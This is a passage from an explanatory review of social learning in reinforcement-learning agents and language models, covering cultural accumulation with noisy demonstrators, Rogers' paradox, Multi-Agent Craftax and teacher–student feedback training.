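Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels that reveal the difference, and acknowledge that in practice it may not be. An error in the reward matters more when the agent is supposed to learn from people. If a person does something that earns less reward because the reward is incomplete, following that person produces high regret. The adversary would select such cases for more training, and the agent would learn to ignore the person just as it would an anti-expert.

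## Imperfect demonstrators and learning across generations

The GoalCycle3D agent followed a bad guide because it had trained only with good ones. Cook and colleagues trained agents with a demonstrator that was sometimes wrong. They wanted each agent to learn from its predecessor, improve on what it did and then demonstrate to the next agents. They call this cultural accumulation, after the way people build up knowledge over generations. An agent that could only copy would never do better than its predecessor, so these agents also had to find things out for themselves and act without a demonstrator by the end of their lives.

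### An oracle with faulty information

One of the two methods works in context and builds on RL², which trains a network's weights so that the network can then learn by updating its memory. An episode consists of several trials in the same world, such as four attempts at the same hidden sequence of digits. The agent's memory carries over from one trial to the next, and its network also receives the latest reward and the current trial number.

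Cook and colleagues add a demonstrator called an oracle because it has privileged information about the whole state of the world, including the solution. They then corrupt some of this information. The oracle pursues a wrong answer as purposefully as a right one, so it behaves more like a mistaken person than a machine that sometimes moves at random.

The agent sees the oracle less and less as the episode goes on. If there are K trials, numbered from 0, the chance of seeing it at any step of trial k is

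p = 1 − k/(K − 1).

With four trials, the chance is 1 in the first, ⅔ in the second, ⅓ in the third and 0 in the last, so the agent has to finish every episode alone.

The agent earns reward only for its own performance, and it learned to use the oracle without an auxiliary loss. The agents in Goal Cycle and GoalCycle3D had failed without one. The difference may come from the size of these worlds, which are so small that training took minutes instead of hundreds of hours.

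### From one generation to the next

After training, the researchers freeze the weights, remove the oracle and put the agents in a world they have not seen. The test then runs as follows:

1. A first generation of three or four agents starts with empty memories, each in its own copy of the world. The only demonstrator is another agent with an empty memory, so there is almost nothing to learn from it.
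2. The software finds the agent that earned the most in its last trial and saves the contents of its memory from the start of that trial.
3. A second generation starts with empty memories in the same world, with that agent as its demonstrator. The software restores the demonstrator's saved memory before every trial, so it keeps repeating its last performance.
4. The new agents see the demonstrator less and less from trial to trial, and the best of them demonstrates to the third generation.

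Every agent in the chain has the same weights, so the generations differ only in what their memories hold. A new agent cannot read its predecessor's memory and has to learn by watching.

In the other method, agents learn in their weights, and a lifetime is an entire training run. Each generation starts with new networks that have random weights. They train by ordinary reinforcement learning in a world that also contains the best agent of the previous generation, whose weights are frozen. The chance of seeing this agent falls from 1 to 0 over the run. No stage uses an oracle, and the first generation has only an untrained network to watch. The hidden sequence or the map of cities stays the same throughout, so an agent can store it in its weights.

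### Three tasks and one long life

In Memory Sequence, an agent has to produce a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, earning 1 point for each correct digit and losing 1 for a mistake. The in-context version uses only three different digits, but a mistake ends the trial, so a lone agent makes slow progress. Even an ideal learner that never repeated a mistake would get only about three digits into the sequence by its fourth trial, on average. If the next generation can learn those digits by watching, it can use its own trials to find the ones that follow.

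Cook and colleagues adapted Goal Cycle to make Goal Sequence. They replaced the cycle with a non-repeating sequence because an agent that knows the cycle has nothing left to discover. In Goal Sequence, the agent moves around a 7 by 7 grid with three types of goal and sees only the nine squares in front of it. It gains a point for reaching the correct next goal and loses a point for reaching a wrong goal.

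The third task is a version of the travelling-salesperson problem, in which an agent must visit every city once by a short route without seeing where all the cities are. The cities lie in a square with sides of length 1. A trip of length d between two cities earns (√2 − d)/√2 points, so a trip to a close neighbour earns almost 1 point and a trip between opposite corners earns none. An agent that returns to a city loses a point, and the trial ends. The in-context version has six cities and the in-weights version has 24.

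The researchers compared each chain with a single agent that had equal experience. If a chain has G generations that each live for a time T, accumulation succeeds when

R_T(π_G) > R_{G·T}(π₁).

The left side is the reward of the last generation, and the right side is the reward of one agent that lives G times as long.

The chains performed best in all three tasks, averaged over ten random seeds. In the in-context version of Memory Sequence, they outperformed the noisy oracles the agents had trained with. In the travelling-salesperson problem, routes became shorter over the generations. With in-weights accumulation, one generation was enough in Memory Sequence to beat an agent that had trained for the equivalent of five generations. The 24-city problem took two generations, and later generations added little.

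These comparisons make the chains look somewhat better than they are. Each generation had between three and eight members, all gathering experience, but the formula counts the experience of only one line of descent. In the six-city problem, the single agent that trained on long episodes made no meaningful progress, so the comparison uses one trained only on short episodes.

An ideal agent with one long life could do everything a chain of generations does, without relearning what it already knew. The chain's advantage therefore probably arises because it is hard to train an agent that keeps improving. For the in-weights method, Cook and colleagues attribute this difficulty to "primacy bias", a network's tendency to settle too early on what it learned first. Periodically resetting the last two layers of a single agent's network also helped, and combining resets with generations helped more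 than either alone.

### Why a perfect teacher makes a worse learner

In Memory Sequence, agents trained with a very accurate oracle were worse at accumulating than those trained with a less accurate one. Agents also did badly when the oracle was too random. In imitation learning, by contrast, better demonstrations usually produce better learners.

The rewards in Memory Sequence suggest why. If the oracle gives the correct digit 80% of the time, copying it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, whereas guessing blindly among three digits loses a third of a point. Copying is worthwhile, but one copied digit in five is wrong. The agent then does best to remember the mistake and try one of the other two digits in the next trial. An agent trained with a perfect oracle gets little practice at recovering from mistakes, because copying never leads to one. If the oracle is right only a third of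 the time, copying is no better than guessing, and the agent has no reason to watch.

At test time, the first generation has to start almost from nothing, and later generations have to add to what they see. An agent that had learned only to copy would do poorly at both. Cook and colleagues give a similar explanation, that accurate oracles make agents rely too much on social learning. They did not test this separately, but it is consistent with the results in Goal Sequence, where each generation usually did slightly worse in the last trial or two, when its demonstrator was mostly or entirely hidden.

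The oracle accuracy that worked best for training was higher in Goal Sequence than in Memory Sequence, though still below 100%. The researchers think this is because an agent in the grid has to find and follow the oracle before it can learn from it. The harder it is for an agent to learn to watch a demonstrator, the more reliable the demonstrator needs to be during training, so developers could not use one error rate in every environment.

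The oracle's errors were accidental. The researchers did not test their agents with a demonstrator that was always wrong, so it is unclear whether this training would have prevented the failure with the anti-expert.

### Rogers' paradox

Anthropologists and biologists had already studied in theory what happens when a population relies too much on copying. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined an animal called the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps work out the right behaviour for themselves, which takes effort. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes less effort but may leave them with an outdated behaviour.

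Let w be a snerdwump's fitness without any information, b the benefit of the right behaviour, and c the share of that benefit that learning alone costs. An individual learner's fitness is then w + b(1 − c), whatever the others do. A copier's fitness depends on p, the share of the population that copies. Somebody learned the copied behaviour first-hand τ generations ago with probability pᵗ⁻¹(1 − p), writing t for τ in the exponent. If the environment has a chance u of being disturbed in each generation, the behaviour is still reliable with probability (1 − u)ᵗ. Adding up all the possible ages gives a copier a fitness of

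w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)),

if copying itself is free.

With the values Rogers uses to draw his graph (w = b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8), individual learners have a fitness of 1.1. The first copier does better, at 1.2, because almost everyone it might copy has up-to-date information. If everyone copied, nobody would check the environment and fitness would fall to 1. Copying therefore spreads until about 56% of the population does it, at which point copiers and individual learners both have a fitness of 1.1, the same as if copying had never existed. Rogers' paradox is that low-effort copying can spread without making the population any better off.

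*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates a population with an AI system that learns from everyone and that anyone can copy without penalty. Adding the system did not change the population's average fitness. The model is very simple, but it illustrates a risk for people as well as agents. If everyone learns from such a system, fewer people may learn directly from the world.

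Rogers' paradox depends on agents copying indiscriminately. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) consider a "critical social learner", which copies first and learns for itself only if copying fails. An agent learning from a moderately noisy oracle does well with much the same policy.

### Why copying won the tournament

To compare many more strategies, Rendell et al. (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, held a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize. The 104 entries controlled simulated agents that could learn 100 behaviours, each with its own payoff, which changed from time to time. In each round an agent could try out a new behaviour, observe one that another agent was performing, or perform one it already knew. Agents earned payoffs only by performing behaviours, and those that earned more had more offspring.

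The winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing, although the organisers had expected a mixture of copying and individual learning to do best. When they rewrote it to learn only by trying things out, it came last. Copying did well even though more than half of all observations in the first stage taught the observer nothing new.

Copying worked because agents normally perform the best behaviour they know, which filters out worse options before an observer sees them. Payoffs in the tournament followed an exponential distribution. If the average payoff is 1, the better of two random behaviours is worth 1.5 on average, and the best of five about 2.3. When the organisers removed this filtering, copying did poorly.

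The winner also paid attention to the age of its information. If it had learned i rounds ago that a behaviour was worth v, it estimated the current value as

v(1 − q)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − q)ⁱ),

where q is its estimate of the chance that a payoff changes in a round and m is its estimate of the average payoff. Old information therefore counted for less, and more so in a world that changed quickly. The agents of Cook and colleagues did not need this skill, because the right answer stayed the same for the whole chain.

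The tournament also had a version of Rogers' paradox. Strategies that copied heavily beat the others in competition, but a population using only one such strategy tended to earn less. These strategies depended on new behaviours that others had discovered, or on copying errors that happened to produce something new. When the organisers switched off these errors, populations that only copied could not keep their earnings high.

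### Choosing whom to copy

In Goal Sequence, the software picks the best agent of each generation as the next demonstrator, which is a stronger filter than the tournament's. The agents therefore never have to judge a demonstrator for themselves, except by noticing its mistakes. In Memory Sequence, by contrast, a new agent sees the entire previous generation and has to learn whose answers to use, as Cook and colleagues explain in an appendix on selective social learning.

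In the in-context version, the software lists the demonstrators in order of performance, so the agent can learn to trust whichever one is first. This is a little like judging people by reputation, except that the reputation is always based on an accurate score. In the in-weights version, the researchers say the order doesn't help, and the agent has to learn from experience which member of the previous generation to imitate.

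The chains still accumulated knowledge in Memory Sequence, so they did not depend on software choosing a single demonstrator. But the appendix does not compare the two ways of choosing on the same task, so it does not show how much is lost when agents choose for themselves. Choosing would probably be harder in Goal Sequence, where an agent sees only nine squares and could not watch several demonstrators at once.

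Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, studied a learner with less help. The learner repeatedly chooses between several levers with unknown odds. It sees which levers its peers choose, but not what they win. The peers may be experts, beginners or agents with a different goal, and the learner has to judge its peers using only its own results.

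Its method gives each peer a score,

Z = Σₐ q(a) · v(a)^(1/c),

where q(a) is the learner's own probability that lever a is the best, v(a) is the peer's estimated probability of choosing that lever, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose there are three levers, the learner's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and c is 0.5. A peer that always chooses the first lever scores 0.5. One that always chooses the third scores 0.2, and one that chooses at random scores 0.11. The learner gives most weight to a peer that is decisive and agrees with what the learner has found so far. It combines that peer's choices with its own estimates, and relies on its own judgement when its own score is the highest.

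In simulations with ten levers, this learner benefited from an expert and ignored peers that chose at random or always chose the worst lever. It also did better than a lone learner when its peer was a beginner no better than itself. In one test, a perfect peer gradually became random while a random one became perfect, and the learner switched from following the first to following the second. An earlier method that assumes peers are usually worth following did better than this learner with an expert, but very badly with a peer that always chose the worst lever.

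This caution prevents the learner from following an expert from the start, because it cannot recognise one until it has some results of its own. The learner also learns nothing from a peer that is reliably wrong, although such a peer's choices show which lever to avoid. The lever experiments also involved only one social learner and choices with no lasting consequences.

The GoalCycle3D agent needed to judge its peers more critically, as this learner does. Mirzaei and colleagues built the method of judging peers into their learner, whereas Cook and colleagues' agents learned theirs from reward. Some evidence suggests that people also learn from reward whom to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that a simple, general mechanism for learning from reward can explain several strategies that researchers had treated as separate rules, such as copying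 the majority or copying successful people.

### If only the first generation sees a person

Cook and colleagues used no human demonstrators in their experiments, so they did not test what happens when a person demonstrates a task to the first generation of agents and later generations see only other agents. Any account of what would happen to the person's contribution is therefore an inference from how these agents pass things on and from studies of other learners.

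The inference is safest when the contribution increases the agents' reward. If a person shows the first generation half of a hidden sequence, agents that remember it will score well and become the next demonstrators. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes almost the reverse experiment, with machines as the first demonstrators and people as the learners. The best strategy in the game was to accept three small losses to reach much larger gains, and only one of 600 people in the all-human groups discovered it. In 15 other groups, three trained machines played in the first generation alongside five people. Each person in the next four generations could see the scores of several earlier players and chose one to learn from.

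The machines' strategy survived to the last generation in nine of the 15 groups and died out in the other six. Even a strategy that clearly raises scores can disappear from a small population, although these people had only a few minutes to learn it. In the same groups, no line of learners that began with a human player lasted to the end. People chose to learn from the highest scorer 87% of the time, and the machines scored higher. A human demonstrator's methods would probably disappear in the same way if they scored lower than the agents' own.

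How much knowledge survives also depends on how well each generation understands the last. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, modelled a chain in which each learner makes one observation and passes on its beliefs through a limited channel. When the channel carried less than about 7 bits, later generations knew less than the first. Above about 10 bits, they did almost as well as with perfect communication. In between, knowledge often grew for a while and then stopped. Learning from successful teachers made up for some of the loss. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes chains of simulated game players that mostly improved over ten generations, but in two of the ten games they sometimes got worse, partly because each player learned from a single predecessor.

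It is harder to predict what would happen to a contribution that does not affect the reward, such as a preference for one direction round the cycle in GoalCycle3D. The agent trained in that environment copied the bot's direction faithfully, so an arbitrary habit might last for some time. But even if each generation had a 90% chance of keeping the habit, it would have only about a 35% chance of lasting ten generations.

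*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) credits Griffiths and Kalish with proving that when each learner in a chain sees only what the previous one produced, and all reason by Bayes' rule, the chain ends up reflecting the learners' own prior expectations, regardless of what the first learner saw. The agents in these experiments also learn from reward, which keeps correcting their beliefs about the task. Reward cannot correct their beliefs about anything it leaves out, so on those matters a chain of these agents would probably replace the human prior with whatever is easiest for the network to learn.

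A contribution that lowers the reward is the least likely to be passed on. If a person leaves half-read newspapers alone but the reward favours throwing them away, an agent trained with noisy oracles will probably treat the person's choice as a mistake. It will tend to throw the newspapers away, score higher than any agent that copied the person faithfully, and become the next demonstrator. The second generation might then never see anyone leave a newspaper alone.

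Developers might prevent some of this loss by letting every generation watch a person, or by having people choose the demonstrators instead of ranking them by reward. To measure the loss, researchers could show the first generation in Goal Sequence a recording of a person who always makes a small, unnecessary detour, then count the generations until the detour disappears.

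## Multi-Agent Craftax: an open world where experts did not help

Most of the demonstrators described so far had one thing to show, such as a place or a sequence. In 2025, Ye and colleagues published Multi-Agent Craftax to test whether agents would also learn from experts in a world with many things to do. In it, several agents gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. Agents that could watch experts did no better than agents that could not.

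### A world with 22 achievements

The environment is a multi-player version of Crafter, which Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Crafter is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Each episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 squares, with forests, lakes, mountains and caves. A player sees only the 9 by 7 squares around it. It has to eat, drink and sleep while avoiding zombies, skeletons and lava.

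There are 22 achievements, from drinking water to mining a diamond. A player earns 1 point the first time it completes each one in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 for every point of health it gains or loses. Many achievements depend on others. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, build a table, make a wooden pickaxe there, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine coal and iron, build a furnace and make an iron pickaxe.

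In the multi-player version, each agent earns its own reward and can see the position, possessions and health of any other player in view. If two players reach for the same resource at once, one of them gets it at random.

### Experts the learner cannot see

Ye and colleagues first trained experts by ordinary reinforcement learning. They then froze the experts' weights and trained a new agent in the same world as the experts. The new agent saw the experts throughout each episode, for only the first 50 steps, or never.

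The experts kept building tables and fighting monsters even when the new agent could not see them. This is a careful control, because every learner could use whatever the experts left behind. Animal researchers take a similar precaution, called a ghost control. *Avian Social Learning* (Lefebvre and Boogert, 2010) describes one with starlings. Birds that had watched another starling pull a plug out of a box tended to pull it too, and birds that had watched one push it in tended to push. When the experimenters moved the plug with a fishing line instead, the observers were equally likely to pull or push.

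The learners averaged the following numbers of achievements, with and without the loss for predicting what other agents will do next:

| What the learner saw | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 15.44 | not reported |
| Experts for 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Experts throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |

The experts themselves averaged 15.84. The differences are small compared with the margins of error, which are about 1.3 for each learner. The CT score was −0.056 without the prediction loss and −0.010 with it, both with a margin of about 0.08. (One caption in the paper swaps the two scores, but the averages confirm this order.)

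These scores are not quite comparable with those from GoalCycle3D. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested the same trained agent in three situations, whereas Ye and colleagues trained a separate agent for each. Their scores can therefore also reflect anything that watching experts during training added to an agent's weights.

### Little room to improve

The test could hardly have produced a clearly positive result. A learner that exactly matched the expert, both when it saw the expert throughout and when it saw the expert for only 50 steps, would have a CT score of

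1 − A_solo/E = 1 − 15.44/15.84 ≈ 0.025.

The margin of error is three times as large. To score 0.08, a learner would have needed about 16.7 achievements, almost one more than the expert. Completing all 22 every time would have scored only 0.41, while in GoalCycle3D an agent that earned almost nothing alone could score close to 1.

The result is therefore weak evidence about whether agents could learn from a better expert in a world like this. Ye and colleagues also conclude that experts did not help agents learn faster, but they compared scores after training. That comparison could have missed a gain in speed, because a learner that improved quickly at first could have ended at the same level as the others.

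The people Hafner recorded might not have been much better demonstrators. Five players, who had read the instructions and practised for several hours, averaged 14.3 points over 100 games. The agents that saw no experts scored slightly higher, although they benefited from the invisible experts' tools. Still, people might have been able to show the agents something useful, since the players unlocked all 22 achievements in each of five games.

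With more training, a lone agent needs even less help. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained one for 10 billion steps, 100 times as many as Ye and colleagues used. It completed almost every achievement in each episode, but collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes, partly because of how it was rewarded. Once the agent had earned most of the available points, it had little left to gain and could still lose points through hunger or thirst, while walking into lava carried no penalty. It ended 69% of its episodes that way. When the researchers added a penalty for dying, a change to the reward that a demonstrator would not have made, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds much more often.

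The full version of Craftax, which has nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies, would leave more room for a demonstrator to help. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best agent at the time averaged 18% of the maximum reward, although a person can complete the game. If a learner that earned 18% alone could match a person who earned the maximum, its CT score would be 0.82. The paper's environment shares its name with that of Ye and colleagues but is a different one, and all its agents were beginners. Each agent earned less as the group grew, partly because they competed for resources. An expert might therefore take resources that the learner needs.

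### Why watching did not pay

The experts in Ye and colleagues' world had no hidden information. The map changes in every episode but the rules do not, so an agent can learn the rules by practice and store them in its weights. For example, Naderi and colleagues' lone agent learned that having a diamond in view is valuable only if the agent has an iron pickaxe. Its value estimates reflected this rule in about 96% of the situations they tested. A player does need to find the water, iron and diamonds anew in each episode, but an expert that has just arrived doesn't know where they are either.

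Mistakes also did less harm than in Goal Cycle, where the penalty for a wrong guess was larger than the reward for a right one. In Crafter, trying to make a tool without the right materials has no effect, so a beginner wastes only a step. The beginner also earns a point at each new stage on the way to a diamond, so it can start learning long before it reaches the end.

The long chain of tasks also makes an expert harder to follow. An expert in a maze walks to one place, but an expert looking for a diamond moves between trees, tables and mines over hundreds of steps. A learner that sees the expert make an iron pickaxe can't make one itself unless it already has the materials. If the learner follows closely, the expert may take the nearest iron first.

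Ye and colleagues emphasise another explanation, that the agents seldom saw one another. A player sees 63 of the map's 4,096 squares at a time, or about 1.5%. The prediction loss, which was meant to teach agents about the players around them, therefore had little relevant data. The loss itself seemed to work, since in the examples the researchers examined, an agent could roughly predict how the scene would shift as it moved and where another player would go.

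The researchers tried giving agents a bonus reward for staying close to one another. The agents learned to follow each other but completed fewer achievements. The researchers suggest that agents unskilled at learning from their neighbours gain nothing from being near them and lose time they could have spent exploring. Yet beginners cannot develop that skill without spending time near others.

People also keep their distance when they have nothing to learn from one another. Wu, Deffner and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, had 128 people search for hidden rewards in Minecraft, alone and in groups of four. A splash of blue showed when another player had found something. In some fields the rewards lay in clusters, so one player's success was a clue to where others should look. In the others, where rewards lay at random,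 players in groups stayed further apart and had one another in view less often than expected by chance. The agents' distance from one another may likewise have been a sensible response to their world rather than a failure.

Watching others can even interfere with acting. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language-model agents repeatedly chose between levers, with a limit on how much text they could produce per round. Agents running the Qwen model chose a lever in 98% of rounds when alone, but in only 81% when they could observe others. Reserving half of this text allowance for the choice largely solved the problem, and two of the three models then gained a little from observing. The third, GPT-OSS, still did worse than when alone.

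### Tables that others built

Ye and colleagues also trained groups of four beginners without an expert. The beginners' total scores were similar to an lone agent's, but they more often reached harder achievements, such as collecting coal and building a furnace. The researchers attribute this to shared tools. A table stays where an agent built it, so other agents can use it to make a pickaxe without gathering wood for their own table.

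Agents used a table built by another agent more than 90% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if each of the four agents were equally likely to have built it. The researchers suggest that agents may favour others' tables, perhaps unintentionally. But an agent still earns a point for building its first table, so some may have made their tools at another agent's table and built their own later for the point.

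An agent can use another agent's table without learning from that agent. In the office, a colleague who labels the bins makes the robot's work easier, but when the labels come off, the robot is no better at finding the right bin. Lefebvre and Boogert describe pigeons that followed another bird to hundreds of its food discoveries. When the researchers removed that bird, the followers did not use its technique for finding food, apparently because following it and competing for the food had kept them from noticing the technique.

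The things other animals leave behind can still help an animal learn. *A deepening understanding of animal culture suggests lessons for conservation* defines social learning to include learning from another animal's products, provided the observer learns the behaviour. In *The fourth dimension of tool use*, Fragaszy, Biro and colleagues (2013) studied 11 young capuchin monkeys in Brazil, whose elders crack nuts with heavy stones. The young monkeys handled and struck nuts more often near the stone or log anvils the adults used, whether or not anyone was cracking nuts at the time. Fragaszy and colleagues argue that used tools and broken shells encourage the years of practice the skill requires.

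A table could help a beginner in a similar way, by letting it make a pickaxe early and practise mining. Researchers could test this by placing agents that had trained in groups into empty worlds. If the tables had helped them learn, they should do better there than agents that had always trained alone. If they had only learned to rely on the tables, they should do no better, and perhaps worse.

### Two simple ways to copy

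In simulations by Keßler and colleagues, learners gained from an expert without trying to infer its goals or beliefs. The world was a 10 by 10 grid with walls and four special squares, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points on average. Learners lost a point for each move that brought no positive reward, and an episode ended when the learner found a reward or after 40 moves. A learner that settled for 25 points might never find the square worth 75. The expert had already practised for 120 episodes in the same grid.

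The researchers gave the learners one of two copying rules. The first, decision biasing, changes how a learner chooses its moves:

π = (1 − ω)π_own + ωπ_social.

Here π_own is the learner's own policy, and π_social always picks the move that brings the learner closest to where it last saw the expert. The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the expert influences the choice.

The other rule, value shaping, changes how much reward the learner expects. Whenever the expert takes action a in square s, the learner raises its own estimate for that action by a fixed bonus κ:

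Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ.

The learner can therefore gain a clue about a square it has never visited.

While the expert was present, learners using either decision biasing or value shaping did better than any solitary learner, and those using value shaping matched the expert. After the expert left, value shaping still worked with or without a model of where each move led, but decision biasing worked only with a model.

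Learners with both decision biasing and a model could rehearse moves in the model and correct their estimates for squares off the expert's routes. They eventually overtook the learners with value shaping. They also had an advantage from the start because, unlike the learners without a model, they took walls into account when judging how to get closer to the expert.

The researchers' tuning may have made over-reliance more likely. They chose the social learners' settings, including the strength of copying, to maximize reward during the ten episodes with the expert, whereas for solitary learners they counted all twenty episodes. The tuning therefore did not discourage social learners from depending on an expert that was about to leave, much as nothing had discouraged the grid-world agents that always trained with one.

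These learners had built-in copying rules and an expert that knew the grid, and they could always tell where the expert was. Ye and colleagues' learners had none of these advantages. Researchers could give the expert in Multi-Agent Craftax a map of each new world, so that an agent following the expert would reach iron and diamonds sooner than one searching alone.

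## Language models trained to learn from a teacher in conversation

In February 2026, two overlapping teams at Google DeepMind trained language models in teacher and student roles. To give the teacher knowledge that the student lacked, they showed it the solution to a problem, then had it comment on the student's attempts. The student earned reward for eventually solving the problem, but not for agreeing with the teacher.

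Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, call their version social meta-learning, a term from psychology for how children learn to learn from other people. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, call theirs reinforcement learning with language feedback.

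### One dialogue and one training step

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3, which is much easier than the problems in the experiments. The student adds 50 and 33 and answers 83. The teacher, which has the correct answer, might reply that the student has counted some numbers twice. The student sees the conversation but not the teacher's private information. It works out that 16 numbers are divisible by both 2 and 3, subtracts them and answers 67. A program confirms the answer, and the dialogue ends with a reward of 1. If the student had still been wrong after four turns, the reward would have been 0.

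The student's weights stay fixed during the dialogue, so it learns from the hint in context. Training changes the weights afterwards. The software runs a group of eight dialogues on the same problem, which differ because the student draws its words partly at random. Dialogue k then gets an "advantage" of

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rₖ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight dialogues succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each failure has one of −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. Training makes the student's words in the successful dialogues more likely and its words in the failed ones less likely. It does not single out the sentence that made the difference, but over many problems a habit such as acting on hints should turn up more often among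 the successes.

If all eight dialogues fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing, like the novice in front of the locked door. The teacher's hints make success possible on problems the student could not solve in one attempt. Novices in Goal Cycle needed an auxiliary loss to benefit from experts, but a language model already understands hints well enough to succeed sometimes, and reward can reinforce those successes.

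Cook and colleagues also discounted the reward by a factor of 0.7 per turn. Under the usual definition of discounting, a solution at the third attempt receives 0.49 (0.7²) times the reward of a solution at the first, so training favours students that need less help.

### Longer conversations, other subjects and missing information

The main student was Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. The researchers trained it on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 500 others. They allowed up to ten turns in the test, compared with four in training.

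The most informative comparison is with a model that practised the same problems by reinforcement learning in single attempts, without a teacher. The researchers let this model make 32 attempts at each problem instead of eight, so that both models had a similar amount of practice. The two models did about equally well on their first answers, but the one trained with a teacher did increasingly better than the other as the conversation went on, even beyond the fourth turn. It had evidently learned something about using a conversation as well as more mathematics.

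Cook and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They collected dialogues, kept the successful ones and trained the student to reproduce its own side of them. This helped much less than reinforcement learning, and collecting dialogues of ten turns instead of four made little difference.

A stronger teacher gave more useful hints during the test, but training with one made little difference. A copy of the student that has been given the answer is therefore good enough for training. This kind of teacher is available for any problem with a checkable answer, whereas the GoalCycle3D researchers' method needed somebody to program an expert for every task.

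The skill also transferred between subjects. After training on mathematics, the student made better use of feedback on programming problems, where the teacher could see which tests the student's code had failed. The student's first attempts at these problems were no better than before. A student trained on 2,000 programming problems also made better use of feedback on mathematics.

Another test, Lost in Conversation, takes a complete problem and reveals it piece by piece, as a lazy user might. Nothing in the students' training had resembled this, because every training problem was complete from the start. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems each model solved:

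| Training | Complete problem | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, single attempts | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Reproducing successful dialogues | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| Reinforcement learning in dialogues | 94.1 | 69.9 |

The margins of error for the trained models are 1 or 2 points, so the 7-point gain in the last row is clear. But the same model scored 24 points lower when the information came in pieces. People often explain what they want this way, adding a condition only when they notice it is missing.

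### Learning to ask

A student that lacks information could ask for it. Researchers had already trained models to do this, for example by simulating users and rewarding questions that led to better final answers, but *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that models still rarely ask such questions in practice. Reinforcement learning with a teacher did little to change this at first, and the student was slow to learn that asking was useful.

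Cook and colleagues therefore added a preliminary stage called Q-priming. They generated dialogues in which software replaced a wrong student answer at turn t with a question, with probability 0.75ᵗ. If turns are counted from 1, that is 75% on the first turn and 32% on the fourth. They produced each question by showing the student its failed attempt and the teacher's private solution, then asking it to write an informative query. They then trained the student to produce such questions without seeing the solution, and applied reinforcement learning as before.

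The habit of asking survived the reinforcement learning, and the student solved more Omni-MATH problems than one whose first stage had contained no added questions. On problems revealed in pieces, it was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification, and it made far fewer premature attempts. (This last comparison covers both stages of training, so Q-priming deserves only part of the credit.)

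None of the agents in the grid worlds or GoalCycle3D could ask for anything, so they could learn from the demonstrator only what it happened to show. An office robot that can ask where batteries go does not have to wait until a colleague throws one away. However, the students' questions were about how to solve a problem, so their training gave them no practice in asking what someone would prefer.

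### Reinforcement learning with language feedback

The second method uses almost the same dialogues. Its abbreviation, RL²F, refers to RL², in which a network receives its latest reward as an input. The teacher's comment serves a similar purpose. It comes only after a wrong answer, so the student learns from it both that it failed and why.

Klissarov and colleagues first tested existing models from 2025, three versions of Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, on hard problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. GPT-5 gained more from feedback than the best Gemini model, but all four left many problems unsolved after several rounds. An automatic check found that the teachers had given away the solution in only 0.3% of cases, so the students had mostly worked out their solutions themselves.

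The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B and Omni-MATH and got much the same result. They then tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers. Although this model already criticises and revises its own work, it still gained from training with a teacher. After such training on a private set of mathematics problems, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied mathematics problems, when both received feedback. Training on single attempts improved it only slightly.

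Transcripts suggest how training changed the model's response to hints. In one, the original model gave a wrong answer and, after a correct hint, argued for keeping that answer and repeated it. After a second hint, it repeated the answer without any reasoning. The trained model revised its approach after each hint and reached the solution on its third attempt. Klissarov and colleagues describe the original model as lacking "in-context plasticity", although a few chosen transcripts cannot show how common the problem was.

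The training also helped with other kinds of problems, but unevenly. With a teacher present, the average score on three unfamiliar sets of problems rose from 31.9 to 38.9. Two thirds of this gain came from one set, puzzles about unfamiliar languages, where the score rose from 42 to 56. Single-attempt training did not change the average.

The researchers also tested the trained model on ten tasks without a teacher, such as games and mazes. The average score rose by about 5 points, and the trained model beat both the original and the single-attempt model on seven of the ten. Most of the rise came from sorting words into groups (+19), finding a way through a maze (+12.5) and working out a hidden circuit (+8.5), though the single-attempt model did even better on the circuits. Scores rose much less on the two tasks closest to learning what a person wants, from 29.3 to 32.5 for eliciting a user's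 preferences and from 69.3 to 69.6 for recommending films.

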